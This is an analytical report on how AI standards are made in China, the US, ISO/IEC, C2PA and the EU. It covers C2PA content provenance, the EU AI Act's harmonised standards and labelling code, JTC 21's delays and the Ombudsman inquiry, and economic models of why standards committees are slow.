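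6. **A reader's software checks the record.** It finds the newest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Next it checks the assertions and the ingredients' manifests. Finally, it recomputes the hash of the picture and compares it with the stored one.

In its guidance for developers, C2PA recommends adding a new manifest only after a significant event, such as creating a file or exporting it from an editing program. Signing takes computation and may require an online service, and a longer chain of manifests takes more work to check.

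A successful check shows who signed the record and that the picture has not changed since, but not that the assertions are true. The photographer could have taken a picture of a screen, and the camera would sign it like any other picture. Trust therefore depends on the signer's identity, so a reader who has never heard of the signer learns little from a valid signature.

A C2PA file can keep a signed history of several edits by different companies, while the Chinese "AIGC" field names only the generating service and the last distributor. The C2PA history works only if every tool in the chain supports the format.

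### Why US policy relies on voluntary bodies

The preference for voluntary consensus standards in OMB's Circular A-119 is based on the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain its reasons to OMB.

The circular lists five attributes of a voluntary consensus body: openness, balance among interests, due process, an appeals process, and consensus. ISO and IEC have rules on each. C2PA is harder to classify because it chooses Steering Members by invitation, and they decide who else may join. The circular does not forbid agencies from using a consortium's specification, and notes that such groups write many information technology standards.

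The 1995 Act also makes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, responsible for coordinating federal use of private standards. NIST does research, sends experts to committees and publishes guidance, such as its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. It does not issue binding AI standards for companies.

NIST's instructions on AI changed between the Biden and Trump administrations, though both preferred voluntary standards. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed NIST to write guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025 and made American dominance in AI the goal.

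In 2025, NIST began a pilot project for "zero drafts". Its staff collect public comments, write a first text on a subject such as the documentation of models and datasets, and give it to a private standards body, which puts it through its own consensus process. This gives people who cannot afford to join a committee a chance to influence the first text, though the committee can rewrite it. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative to support industry-led work on standards for AI agents. Four months later, China started a mandatory standard on agent security.

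American agencies have had few AI regulations in which to apply their preference for voluntary consensus standards. Faveri and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, no federal law or regulation applied to systems such as large language models. Government purchasing has more influence. Wasi and colleagues cite the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which became a de facto requirement for suppliers after a presidential order on cybersecurity and changes in purchasing rules. They want standardised AI risk labels to spread in the same way.

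### Who takes part

ISO and IEC describe their process as open, and formally it is, since any national body may join SC 42. A company or charity cannot join as a voting member, so it has to persuade its national body to appoint its expert or adopt its position.

Americans take part in SC 42 through an advisory group administered by INCITS (ANSI, 2025). INCITS is a standards committee that charges its members fees and is run by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies. An American civil liberties group that wants to change ISO/IEC 42001 would thus start by paying to join a forum run by the industry. It would then have to win over the rest of the advisory group, which has a single vote in SC 42.

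ISO and IEC do not pay the experts. The Directives count travel and experts' time among the costs of the work, and in practice employers bear most of them. The October 2024 meeting lasted five days, and SC 42 also meets in cities as far apart as Seoul and Delhi. A large company can treat this as a business expense, while a charity may have to give up other work. It is also difficult to follow the work from outside, because ISO restricts the committee's working documents to account holders and the finished standards are not free, unlike China's mandatory ones.

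SC 42 reports more than 800 experts but gives no breakdown by employer, so industry's share is hard to measure. Listing experts by country can also hide who employs them. In 2024, SC 42 appointed Marta Janczarski, listed under Ireland, to lead the working group for ISO/IEC 42001. A year later, Faveri and colleagues listed her among their advisers as Microsoft's national standards officer. The Directives require working group leaders to act internationally, not for their country, and appointed experts to act in a personal capacity. These rules guard against open lobbying but do not change who employs the leaders and experts.

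Outside organisations can also take part as liaisons, which may comment but not vote. ISO lists 29 for SC 42. Three clearly represent consumers, workers or civil liberties: Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Most of the others are industry associations, technical organisations or intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. Consumers International and the trade union confederation can propose new standards and appoint experts, some of whom may lead projects. The law centre can take part in only one working group and needs an invitation to attend full committee meetings.

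Critics argue that this imbalance affects the content of standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that industry's role in setting standards for the EU's AI Act could weaken the limits on AI agents. Wasi and colleagues, who favour international AI standards, warn that established companies can capture the process and impose compliance costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source compares drafts of a standard to show that companies removed a requirement that others wanted. A committee's membership shows who could have influenced a standard, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they changed.

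SC 42 replies that participation is growing. The number of national bodies rose by about 15% in a year, and the committee says that more than a third come from developing countries. About half of the roughly 250 people at its full meetings attend online, which cuts travel costs, and twice-yearly workshops let outsiders comment on its work. These measures help most with geography and travel, and less with the problems of a consumer group whose one technical specialist must choose among 61 active projects.

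C2PA has a free Contributor level, a cheaper tier for non-profits and a specification that anyone can read without paying. A newsroom or human rights group that joins as a free member can propose technical changes in the working groups open to it, but has no say in who sits on the Steering Committee.

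## How does a voluntary standard gain legal force in the European Union?

ISO/IEC 42001 and C2PA's specification have no legal effect unless a law or contract refers to them. The European Union has a fixed procedure for giving voluntary standards legal effect, and the European Commission controls the first and last steps. The EU has used this method for product safety since 1985, when it introduced the New Approach, under which laws state only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to European standards.

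The AI Act applies the method to high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For example, the Act requires such systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but does not specify how accurate a program that ranks job applicants must be, or how to measure its accuracy.

### From request to citation

The European Commission starts by sending the standards bodies a standardisation request, which sets out the legal requirements the standards should cover. It sent its first AI request, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal. In June 2025 it replaced M/593 with M/613, which is based on the final Act. In its guide to AI standards, the Commission lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management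 and conformity assessment.

CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies, as they do at SC 42, the international AI committee. When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to public comment, and their national members then take a formal vote.

The European Commission sends observers to JTC 21 but does not draft standards or vote on them. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered with the committee, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. The observers attend meetings, explain the law to the experts and warn them about faults that would stop the Commission from accepting a standard. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems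 with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission assesses it against a checklist. The text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible, which Bisconti and Galisai point out is hard to achieve for generative AI. Requirements should also concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of a company. That criterion is an awkward fit for a quality management standard, which is mostly about the company, but the AI Act itself requires providers to have a quality management system.

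If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. An annex shows which clauses of the standard correspond to which provisions of the Act. Once the reference is published, a firm that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, so authorities have to disprove compliance instead of the firm having to prove it.

An authority can still show that a particular product breaks the law. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

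### Articles 40 and 41

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, high-risk systems and general-purpose AI models that follow a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. Firms that don't follow the standard may prove compliance by other means.

For some products, this choice also determines who checks them. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may assess the system itself if it applies the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it needs an independent assessment.

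Article 41 gives the Commission a fallback. The Commission can adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements that it issues itself. Under the 2024 text it may do this in four situations:

- no European standards body accepts its request;
- the standards arrive late;
- they do not comply with the request;
- they do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.

The Commission must also have cited no standard on the subject and expect to cite none within a reasonable period.

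Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it has to repeal the specification. Common specifications are the part of the European system closest to a Chinese mandatory standard, because officials decide the content, but a provider can legally depart from them if it shows that its own solution is at least equivalent.

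JTC 21 has missed its deadlines, so one of the four situations has already arisen. The Commission nevertheless told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It was waiting because standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and other groups. If officials wrote the specifications themselves, they would have to find that expertise elsewhere.

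### A quality management standard for AI providers

EN 18286:2026 is the only AI standard to have completed the whole procedure so far. Suppose that a fictional German company, Feldmann, sells software that ranks job applicants. Hiring software is high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 17 requires Feldmann to have a documented quality management system. The system must include:

- a strategy for complying with the law;
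- procedures for designing, testing and validating the software;
- procedures for managing data and risks;
- monitoring of the software after sale, and reporting of serious incidents;
- record-keeping, communication with authorities, and a clear division of responsibility among managers and staff.

EN 18286 covers systems of this kind. In *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the edition of the draft published by the German standards body DIN, the first steps are to identify the regulatory requirements and determine the scope of the system. Feldmann would therefore begin by listing its legal duties and build its procedures around them.

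CEN's agreements with ISO allow it to adopt international standards in full, so the Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 would be enough for Article 17. It concluded that the standard was unsuitable because its concept of risk and its objective differed too much from the AI Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If Feldmann's software slightly favoured men, the effect on the company's objectives might be small, while the harm to women who lost interviews could be serious. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an organisation to assess its effects on people, but it lets the organisation decide what level of risk is acceptable.

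According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC links the standard especially to Article 17. If Feldmann follows the standard, authorities must presume that its quality management system meets the requirements the standard covers.

The citation does not cover the rest of the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the other requested standards were still in development. Feldmann must therefore find its own way to show that its training data are good enough, that its rankings are accurate and that a recruiter can overrule them. The EU has postponed these duties, so Feldmann has until December 2027. It also cannot use its quality system as proof that the software is fair.

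Developers of general-purpose models cannot rely on EN 18286 either. The Commission has not requested standards for their duties and refers these developers to a separate code of practice.

### Article 50 and the labelling code

The EU has not used harmonised standards for labelling AI content. None of the ten subjects in the Commission's standardisation request covers labelling, and the presumption of conformity in Article 40 does not apply to the labelling duties in Article 50 of the Act. The Commission has instead supported a code of practice.

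Article 50 itself is binding. It divides the work between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Its main duties on AI content and chatbots are:

- Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of generators must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it.
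- Deployers must disclose deepfakes.
- Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Some providers with generators already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking duty.

The Act requires the machine-readable marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but does not name a method. The code fills this gap. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

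According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the drafters concluded that no existing technique meets all four criteria. The code therefore calls for signatories to combine layers of marking where one is not enough, such as metadata and a watermark, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

Lanhe, the fictional image-generator company, needs only the "AIGC" metadata field for its implicit label in China. If it offered the generator in France and signed the code, it would probably add a signed C2PA record and a watermark to each picture. A screenshot of the picture would lose the C2PA record, but a newspaper that received it could still check it with Lanhe's watermark detector. Lanhe would have to provide the detector, because signatories to the code are expected to give users, journalists, researchers and authorities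 a way to check content.

Eric Munch of the European Audiovisual Observatory describes the other commitments in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Providers promise to make marks as hard to remove as they can, to test their marking and detection tools before putting a generator on the market, and to document how they comply. Deployers agree to use an icon or label that people notice immediately under normal conditions. This can be an EU icon or an equivalent, and for audio the code allows a spoken notice. These instructions are closer to performance requirements than those of China's GB 45438-2025, which fixes the size of the lettering.

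If the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, approve the code as adequate, signatories may use its measures to demonstrate compliance. A firm that does not sign must show national authorities that its own measures are good enough. Neither kind of firm gets the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard, which would require the authorities to presume that the firm complies.

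The practical difference may be small for a company that carries out every commitment. A national authority would struggle to argue that the company's marking was inadequate after the member states' representatives had approved the method. The difference matters more when the facts are uncertain, for example if a watermark often fails after compression and nobody can say whether a better one was feasible. The company would then have to defend its marking without a presumption in its favour.

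### Are harmonised standards part of EU law?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but their standards can determine how firms comply with a law passed by elected politicians. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with the consequences in two judgments.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), arose when a building contractor sued its supplier over stone containing pyrite that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The dispute involved a harmonised standard for that kind of stone, and Irish judges asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a standard that a private body had written. The Court ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal. It stressed that the Commission starts the process, subjects the work to "detailed monitoring" and controls publication. The Commission later moved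 the references from the Official Journal's information series to its legislation series.

In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and on nickel in products such as earrings. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. The Court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law.

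The Commission now accepts that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law, which have included EN 18286 since its citation in October 2026. EN 18286 is still on sale, for instance in iTeh Standards' catalogue *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so the ruling gives readers a right to request the text but does not stop its sale.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry into JTC 21

Both judgments were about finished standards, but a later complaint was about how JTC 21 was drafting the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, made the complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It said that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public could see neither the minutes nor the names and employers of the experts. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose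 members must declare conflicts of interest.

In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the European Ombudsman's inquiry in September 2025, Anjinho argued that the committee would have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones. For Feldmann's software, for example, an accuracy standard might have to set the largest acceptable difference in error rates between men and women, which engineering alone cannot determine.

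CEN and CENELEC replied through the Commission. Under their rules, working documents should stay within the bodies cooperating on the work, and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what without consent. They said that anyone interested can comment during the public enquiry, and that for AI they had gone further than usual, with a dedicated website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can learn from these channels what the committee is working on, but not who argued for a particular clause.

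The Commission defended the standards bodies on three grounds. The first was that drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law because they have no legal effect, so the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not apply to them. This reading is reasonable, but it gives the public a right to the text only after the important choices have been made. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted that the Court had not decided whether there might also be an overriding public interest in documents from the drafting process.

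Second, the Commission argued that the committee needs people from industry, and that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good argument against copying the expert-group rules in full, but it is much weaker against the complainant's request to publish the experts' affiliations, because disclosure would not exclude anyone. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect of disclosure on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

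Third, the Commission argued that the committee is more diverse than the complaint suggested. It cited an internal questionnaire from 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot see how many experts replied or whether the independents include consultants with industry clients. The Commission also said it held no official statistics on the subject and the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

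There is better evidence that consumer groups and trade unions can take part. The EU gives annual grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standardisation. The grants average €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation, and cover all their standards work, not just AI. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and the small-business organisation leads the group responsible for quality management. Such groups are better placed to take part in JTC 21 than in SC 42, where ISO and IEC leave participants to find their own funding. However, the Commission acknowledges that long procedures and costs still limit their participation.

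Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its reviews of the substance were meaningful. She also suggested ways to encourage CEN and CENELEC to open up their procedures. The Commission can act on these suggestions when it writes future requests and awards grants, but the standards bodies can refuse a request if they do not accept its conditions.

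## How long does each route take, and why?

China's labelling standard went from public draft to binding rule in about a year. The European Union took more than three years from requesting its AI standards to publishing the first one, and the rest were still in development in late October 2026.

| Standard | Starting point | Draft out for comment or vote | Publication | Legal effect | Start to publication |
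|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB 45438-2025 | August 2023: TC260 finishes a non-binding labelling guide | September 2024 | March 2025 | Binding from 1 September 2025 | 19 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | April 2018: SC 42 first meets | October 2023 (final draft) | December 2023 | None of its own | At most 68 months |
| C2PA specification 1.0 | February 2021: the coalition forms | September 2021 | January 2022 | None of its own | 11 months |
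| EN 18286 | May 2023: the Commission requests standards | October 2025 | July 2026 | Presumption of conformity from 14 October 2026 | 38 months |

The figure for ISO/IEC 42001 is an upper limit, because SC 42 did not start all its projects at its first meeting. C2PA has kept revising its specification, releasing version 2.0 in January 2024 and version 2.3 in February 2026.

According to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, Chinese officials allowed about six months between publication and enforcement so that companies could study the rules and build the necessary functions. Drafting, consultation and approval after the public draft therefore took only about six months.

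### Why the dates are not like for like

The four documents differ greatly in scope. GB 45438-2025 mainly specifies what a label looks like and which entries go in a metadata field. EN 18286 covers a company's whole quality system, and its clauses must match the duties in the AI Act closely enough for the Commission to accept them.

Comparing documents on similar subjects is fairer. Like GB 45438-2025, C2PA's first specification sets a format for information about a file, and it took less time to produce if the August 2023 guide counts as the start of the Chinese work. The two slowest documents in the table are both management system standards, one international and one European. In this small group, the subject predicts speed better than whether a government or a private body wrote the text.

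The EU's labelling code also took less time than most of its high-risk standards. The Commission consulted on the code from 4 September to 9 October 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and published the final version in 2026. Most of the high-risk standards it had requested in 2023 were still drafts at that point. Independent experts wrote the code and national standards bodies did not have to vote on it, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the narrower task and how much to the simpler procedure.

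### How the European standards fell behind

The Commission's May 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025. The EU did not publish the final AI Act until July 2024, so for the first 14 months the experts were drafting standards for a law that could still change. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission issued a new request based on the final Act and moved the deadline to August 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament briefing.

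Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gave three reasons for the delay in 2025. The standards were complex and the bodies short of resources, JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory, and the Commission had asked for standards on subjects where no established practice existed. The last reason is particularly important for AI, because JTC 21 had to decide what counts as adequate human oversight of a hiring program without the kind of working examples that a committee standardising a plug can choose from.

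Smith also shows that late standards are common in the EU. The revision of a cement standard has taken more than a decade. Some cybersecurity duties for radio equipment had no harmonised standard until 2025, and nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessment. The speed of AI research cannot explain the cement delay, so at least part of the problem lies in the European procedure.

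ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported in September that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards for the AI Act jointly with ISO and IEC. European experts kept control of the text but gave up the chance to write one version for both European and international use. A joint text might have arrived sooner but still failed the Commission's review, since the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty.

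Drafting took up most of the time needed to produce EN 18286. The working group agreed its draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, 29 months after the Commission's first request. Public comment ran until 22 January 2026, and the iTeh Standards record shows the formal approval vote closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert gives 12 July as the date of adoption. The steps after the working group's agreement took about nine months, a quarter of the total.

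### The attempt to speed up

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards, which oversee all their standards work, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until it had dealt with public comments on the requested standards. Two weeks later the boards took two stronger measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out:

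- If the vote at the public enquiry stage is positive, JTC 21 may publish the standard without a further formal vote.
- A small drafting group, made up of experts already active in the committee, finishes six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups then see the drafts for information and final comments.

The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, that the decision had met strong opposition from specialists in the committee and that critics thought it broke the bodies' own rules. The law firm CMS summarised the disagreement as one between speed and consensus. Critics said a smaller drafting circle and compressed steps would weaken consensus, while supporters replied that existing rules allowed the shorter procedure and the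 public could still comment. The chair of JTC 21 then worked with the groups' leaders to plan how to carry out the decision while taking the experts' concerns into account.

One weakness of the shortcut is that when JTC 21 skips the formal vote, it leaves comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard. Suppose a national body supports a draft on accuracy but finds that one of the draft's tests gives unreliable results. JTC 21 could publish the standard with the faulty test and correct it later. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but if it missed the fault, firms would get a presumption of conformity from a test that the committee already knew to be doubtful.

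A year later, the measures had produced no harmonised standard. EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard under the Act in late October 2026, but it was not one of the six delayed drafts and went through the usual formal vote. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, was open for comment in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). That left JTC 21 about seven weeks after comments closed to reach publication by the end of the year, as the boards had planned.

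EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of public comment to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in September 2027, less than three months before the first high-risk duties apply. JTC 21 could save some time by skipping the formal vote, but a critical response to the draft could cause a longer delay.

### Postponing the law

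The EU dealt with the missing standards by changing the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied.

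| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the Regulation's preamble, delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

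Instead of postponing, the EU could have kept the original dates and left firms to prove compliance in their own ways, at their own expense, or the Commission could have issued common specifications. Because of the postponement, job applicants and others these systems assess will wait up to 16 months longer for the Act's protections.

Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, describes the changes as more cosmetic than real and says that the delay only bought the EU time. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which finished standards would not change. But a company that accepted all of the Act's duties would still benefit from a standard that explained how to meet them.

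The episode shows a drawback of the EU's mixed approach that neither pure route has. The EU passed the duties first and relied on private committees to finish the technical details before a fixed date. When the committees were late, legislators had to choose between enforcing the law without those details and changing it. By contrast, C2PA could publish its specification a year late without affecting any law, and China issued its labelling rules and its standard together.

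### Why committees are slow

Formal procedure accounts for only part of the time, and most of the rest goes on writing and arguing. Under ISO and IEC's 2026 rules, the normal voting and comment periods add up to at least 38 weeks. The two comment periods for a Chinese mandatory standard normally add up to at least 13 weeks. The difference is roughly six months, whereas the slowest committees take years.

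Economists have studied why companies take so long to agree on a common standard when they all want one. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988) compares setting a standard by committee with leaving it to the market. In its model, two companies each prefer their own technology, but each would rather adopt the other's than have no common standard.

In the committee, the companies negotiate before either commits to a technology. At each meeting, a company can insist on its own technology or give way. If both insist, they meet again, and if they still disagree when time runs out, there is no common standard. In the market, a company can commit to its own technology without negotiating and hope that the other follows, but if both commit at the same time, they are stuck with incompatible products.

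A company on a committee loses little by holding out for its preferred standard, since the penalty is usually another meeting. This is why, in Farrell and Saloner's model, a committee is slower than the market but more likely to agree on a common standard. The committee did better overall, even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which companies negotiate but can also act alone, did better still. C2PA resembles this system because its members can release products while they negotiate the next version.

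The model fits file formats better than quality management. If the makers of two image generators disagree about a format, either can launch a product and try to win the market. Feldmann, the fictional company that sells hiring software, could also launch its own quality system, but commercial success would not give that system a presumption of conformity, so Feldmann needs the committee to finish.

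In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012), Farrell and Timothy Simcoe argued that the delay can help by selecting the better proposal. They modelled consensus as a war of attrition, a contest won by the side that holds out longer. Each company knows how good its own proposal is but cannot prove it to its rival. A company with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer.

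A simplified version with invented figures shows the trade-off. Two companies each propose a metadata format, and each privately knows its own proposal's quality, *q*, a score between 0 and 1. All scores are equally likely. If its own proposal wins, a company gains €60 million multiplied by its score. Each month of argument costs each company €1 million. The standard solution to such a contest is that a company holds out for this many months before it gives way:

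```
60 × (−q − ln(1 − q))
```

If one company's proposal scores 0.5 and its rival's scores 0.8, the first company gives up after about 12 months and the second wins, though it would have held out for about 49. Across all possible pairs of scores, the argument lasts 10 months on average and the winning proposal has an average score of two-thirds. Tossing a coin would take no time, but it would lower the average score to one-half.

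The companies themselves would do better with the coin toss, which leaves them €30 million. In the war of attrition, the winner gains €40 million on average, but the two companies together spend €20 million on the argument, leaving €20 million. The delay is worthwhile only if the public values the better format at more than the €10 million difference plus the cost of waiting. That is plausible for a format that billions of files will use for decades, but less so for one that the next generation of image generators will make obsolete.

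In the example, doubling the prize from €60 million to €120 million doubles the average delay to 20 months, and so does halving the monthly cost of arguing. The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties could therefore slow the committee down, because companies that do not yet need the standards lose less by holding out. However, another missed deadline would embarrass CEN and CENELEC, and their technical boards have already shown that they will intervene.

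### Evidence from internet standards

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Simcoe tested the link between commercial stakes and delay using data from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical rules. Between 1993 and 2003, the IETF became slower at producing standards as the internet turned from a largely academic network into a large business.

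The IETF keeps public records of its drafts and discussions, so Simcoe could measure how long proposals took and who took part. He estimated commercial involvement in each group by comparing the company email addresses in its discussions with those from universities and non-profits, a measure he called the "suit-to-beard ratio".

Companies may join the groups with the hardest technical problems, so a link between company involvement and delay would be weak evidence that companies cause the delay. Simcoe therefore compared IETF proposals that become official standards with those published only for information or as experiments. Both kinds involve engineering work and review, but companies have more reason to fight over an official standard. If commercial conflict causes delay, greater company involvement should slow official standards more than the other documents.

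Simcoe found this pattern and linked the slowdown to conflicts that the internet's commercialisation had created. The comparison with informational documents makes it less likely that harder technology alone explains the delay, but it cannot rule out that companies were drawn to standards that were more difficult in ways those documents were not.

The IETF traditionally works by "rough consensus" and does not hold formal votes of its members. Even where no company has a formal veto, objectors can prolong the process by raising new problems and demanding further revisions. The same could happen under the European shortcut, which removed a final vote but not the disagreements that had kept the six drafts in the working groups.

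Simcoe's evidence supports commercial interests as an explanation for delay at JTC 21 but does not prove it. AI standards involve the same kind of commercial interests, and perhaps larger ones, but JTC 21 also has to interpret a law and protect people who do not take part in the drafting. A trade union that objects to a weak oversight requirement may cause as much delay as a company that objects to a strict one, and the delay the union causes may improve the text. Researchers could separate these causes if they had JTC 21's drafts and the experts' affiliations, which the committee does not publish.

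### Why does state drafting take less time?

China's labelling project was well organised. One regulator prepared the standard and the administrative rules together, whereas the EU divided the work among legislators, the Commission and two private standards bodies.

GB 45438-2025 also left out several difficult matters, including mandatory watermarks and a minimum detection rate for platforms. A standards body can finish much sooner if it postpones the hardest decisions or leaves them to someone else.

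China has also moved quickly on broader subjects, so a narrow task is only part of the explanation. TC260 published a non-binding version of its safety requirements for generative AI services in February 2024. The national version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect about 20 months later, with limits on illegal training data and a 90% pass mark for a model's answers. A committee could debate figures like these for years. The drafters had an easier job in one respect, because the standard is formally voluntary and did not have to satisfy the rules for mandatory ones.

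The power to end an argument probably matters most for subjects like these. A Chinese ministry can go ahead over companies' objections. In the terms of Farrell and Simcoe's model, the regulator stops the war of attrition and picks a winner. This saves months of argument but loses the information the argument would have revealed about which proposal is better. Pilots and public comments can replace some of that information, but outsiders cannot judge how well China's labelling pilots did this without seeing the results.

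Standards for AI agents may allow a fairer comparison. The American initiative and the Chinese mandatory project cover overlapping subjects and started only four months apart, so the difference in their finishing dates should be better evidence about the two routes than comparing a label with a quality system.

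## Do the requirements keep up with the technology?

Even a standard published quickly can soon go out of date. How long it stays useful depends on what kind of requirements it contains and who may change them.

### Uncertain markets and settled ones

The most direct evidence on whether government rules or agreed standards suit a changing market comes from *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017). The paper uses German firms' answers about their new products and processes in the Community Innovation Survey to study how formal standards and regulation affect innovation efficiency at different levels of market uncertainty. Innovation efficiency is roughly how much innovation a firm gets for what it spends.

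In markets with low uncertainty, formal standards lowered innovation efficiency and regulation raised it. In markets with high uncertainty, both effects were reversed.

Blind and his co-authors had expected a difference because of information asymmetry and regulatory capture. Their argument, simplified, is that in an unsettled market companies know much more than officials about which solutions will work, so a regulator is more likely to require the wrong one. Once the market settles, officials know enough to write sensible rules, while established companies can use committees to write standards that suit themselves.

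AI looks like a highly uncertain market, so the result seems to favour ISO/IEC 42001 or C2PA over a Chinese mandatory standard. But the study measured innovation, and a government may accept less of it in return for better protection. The evidence on cause is also weak. *Standards and innovation* (Blind, 2022), a review written for ISO, notes that research still has to move from correlations to causes, and that more innovative companies take part more in writing standards. Most studies also cover mature sectors, according to *Standards and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam, 2025). That review restates the 2017 result correctly in one section, but its summary suggests the reverse for volatile markets, so second-hand accounts of the result can be unreliable.

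Some AI standards also fit neither of the study's categories. For example, harmonised standards are private texts with legal effect, and GB 45438-2025 is a technical standard with the force of regulation.

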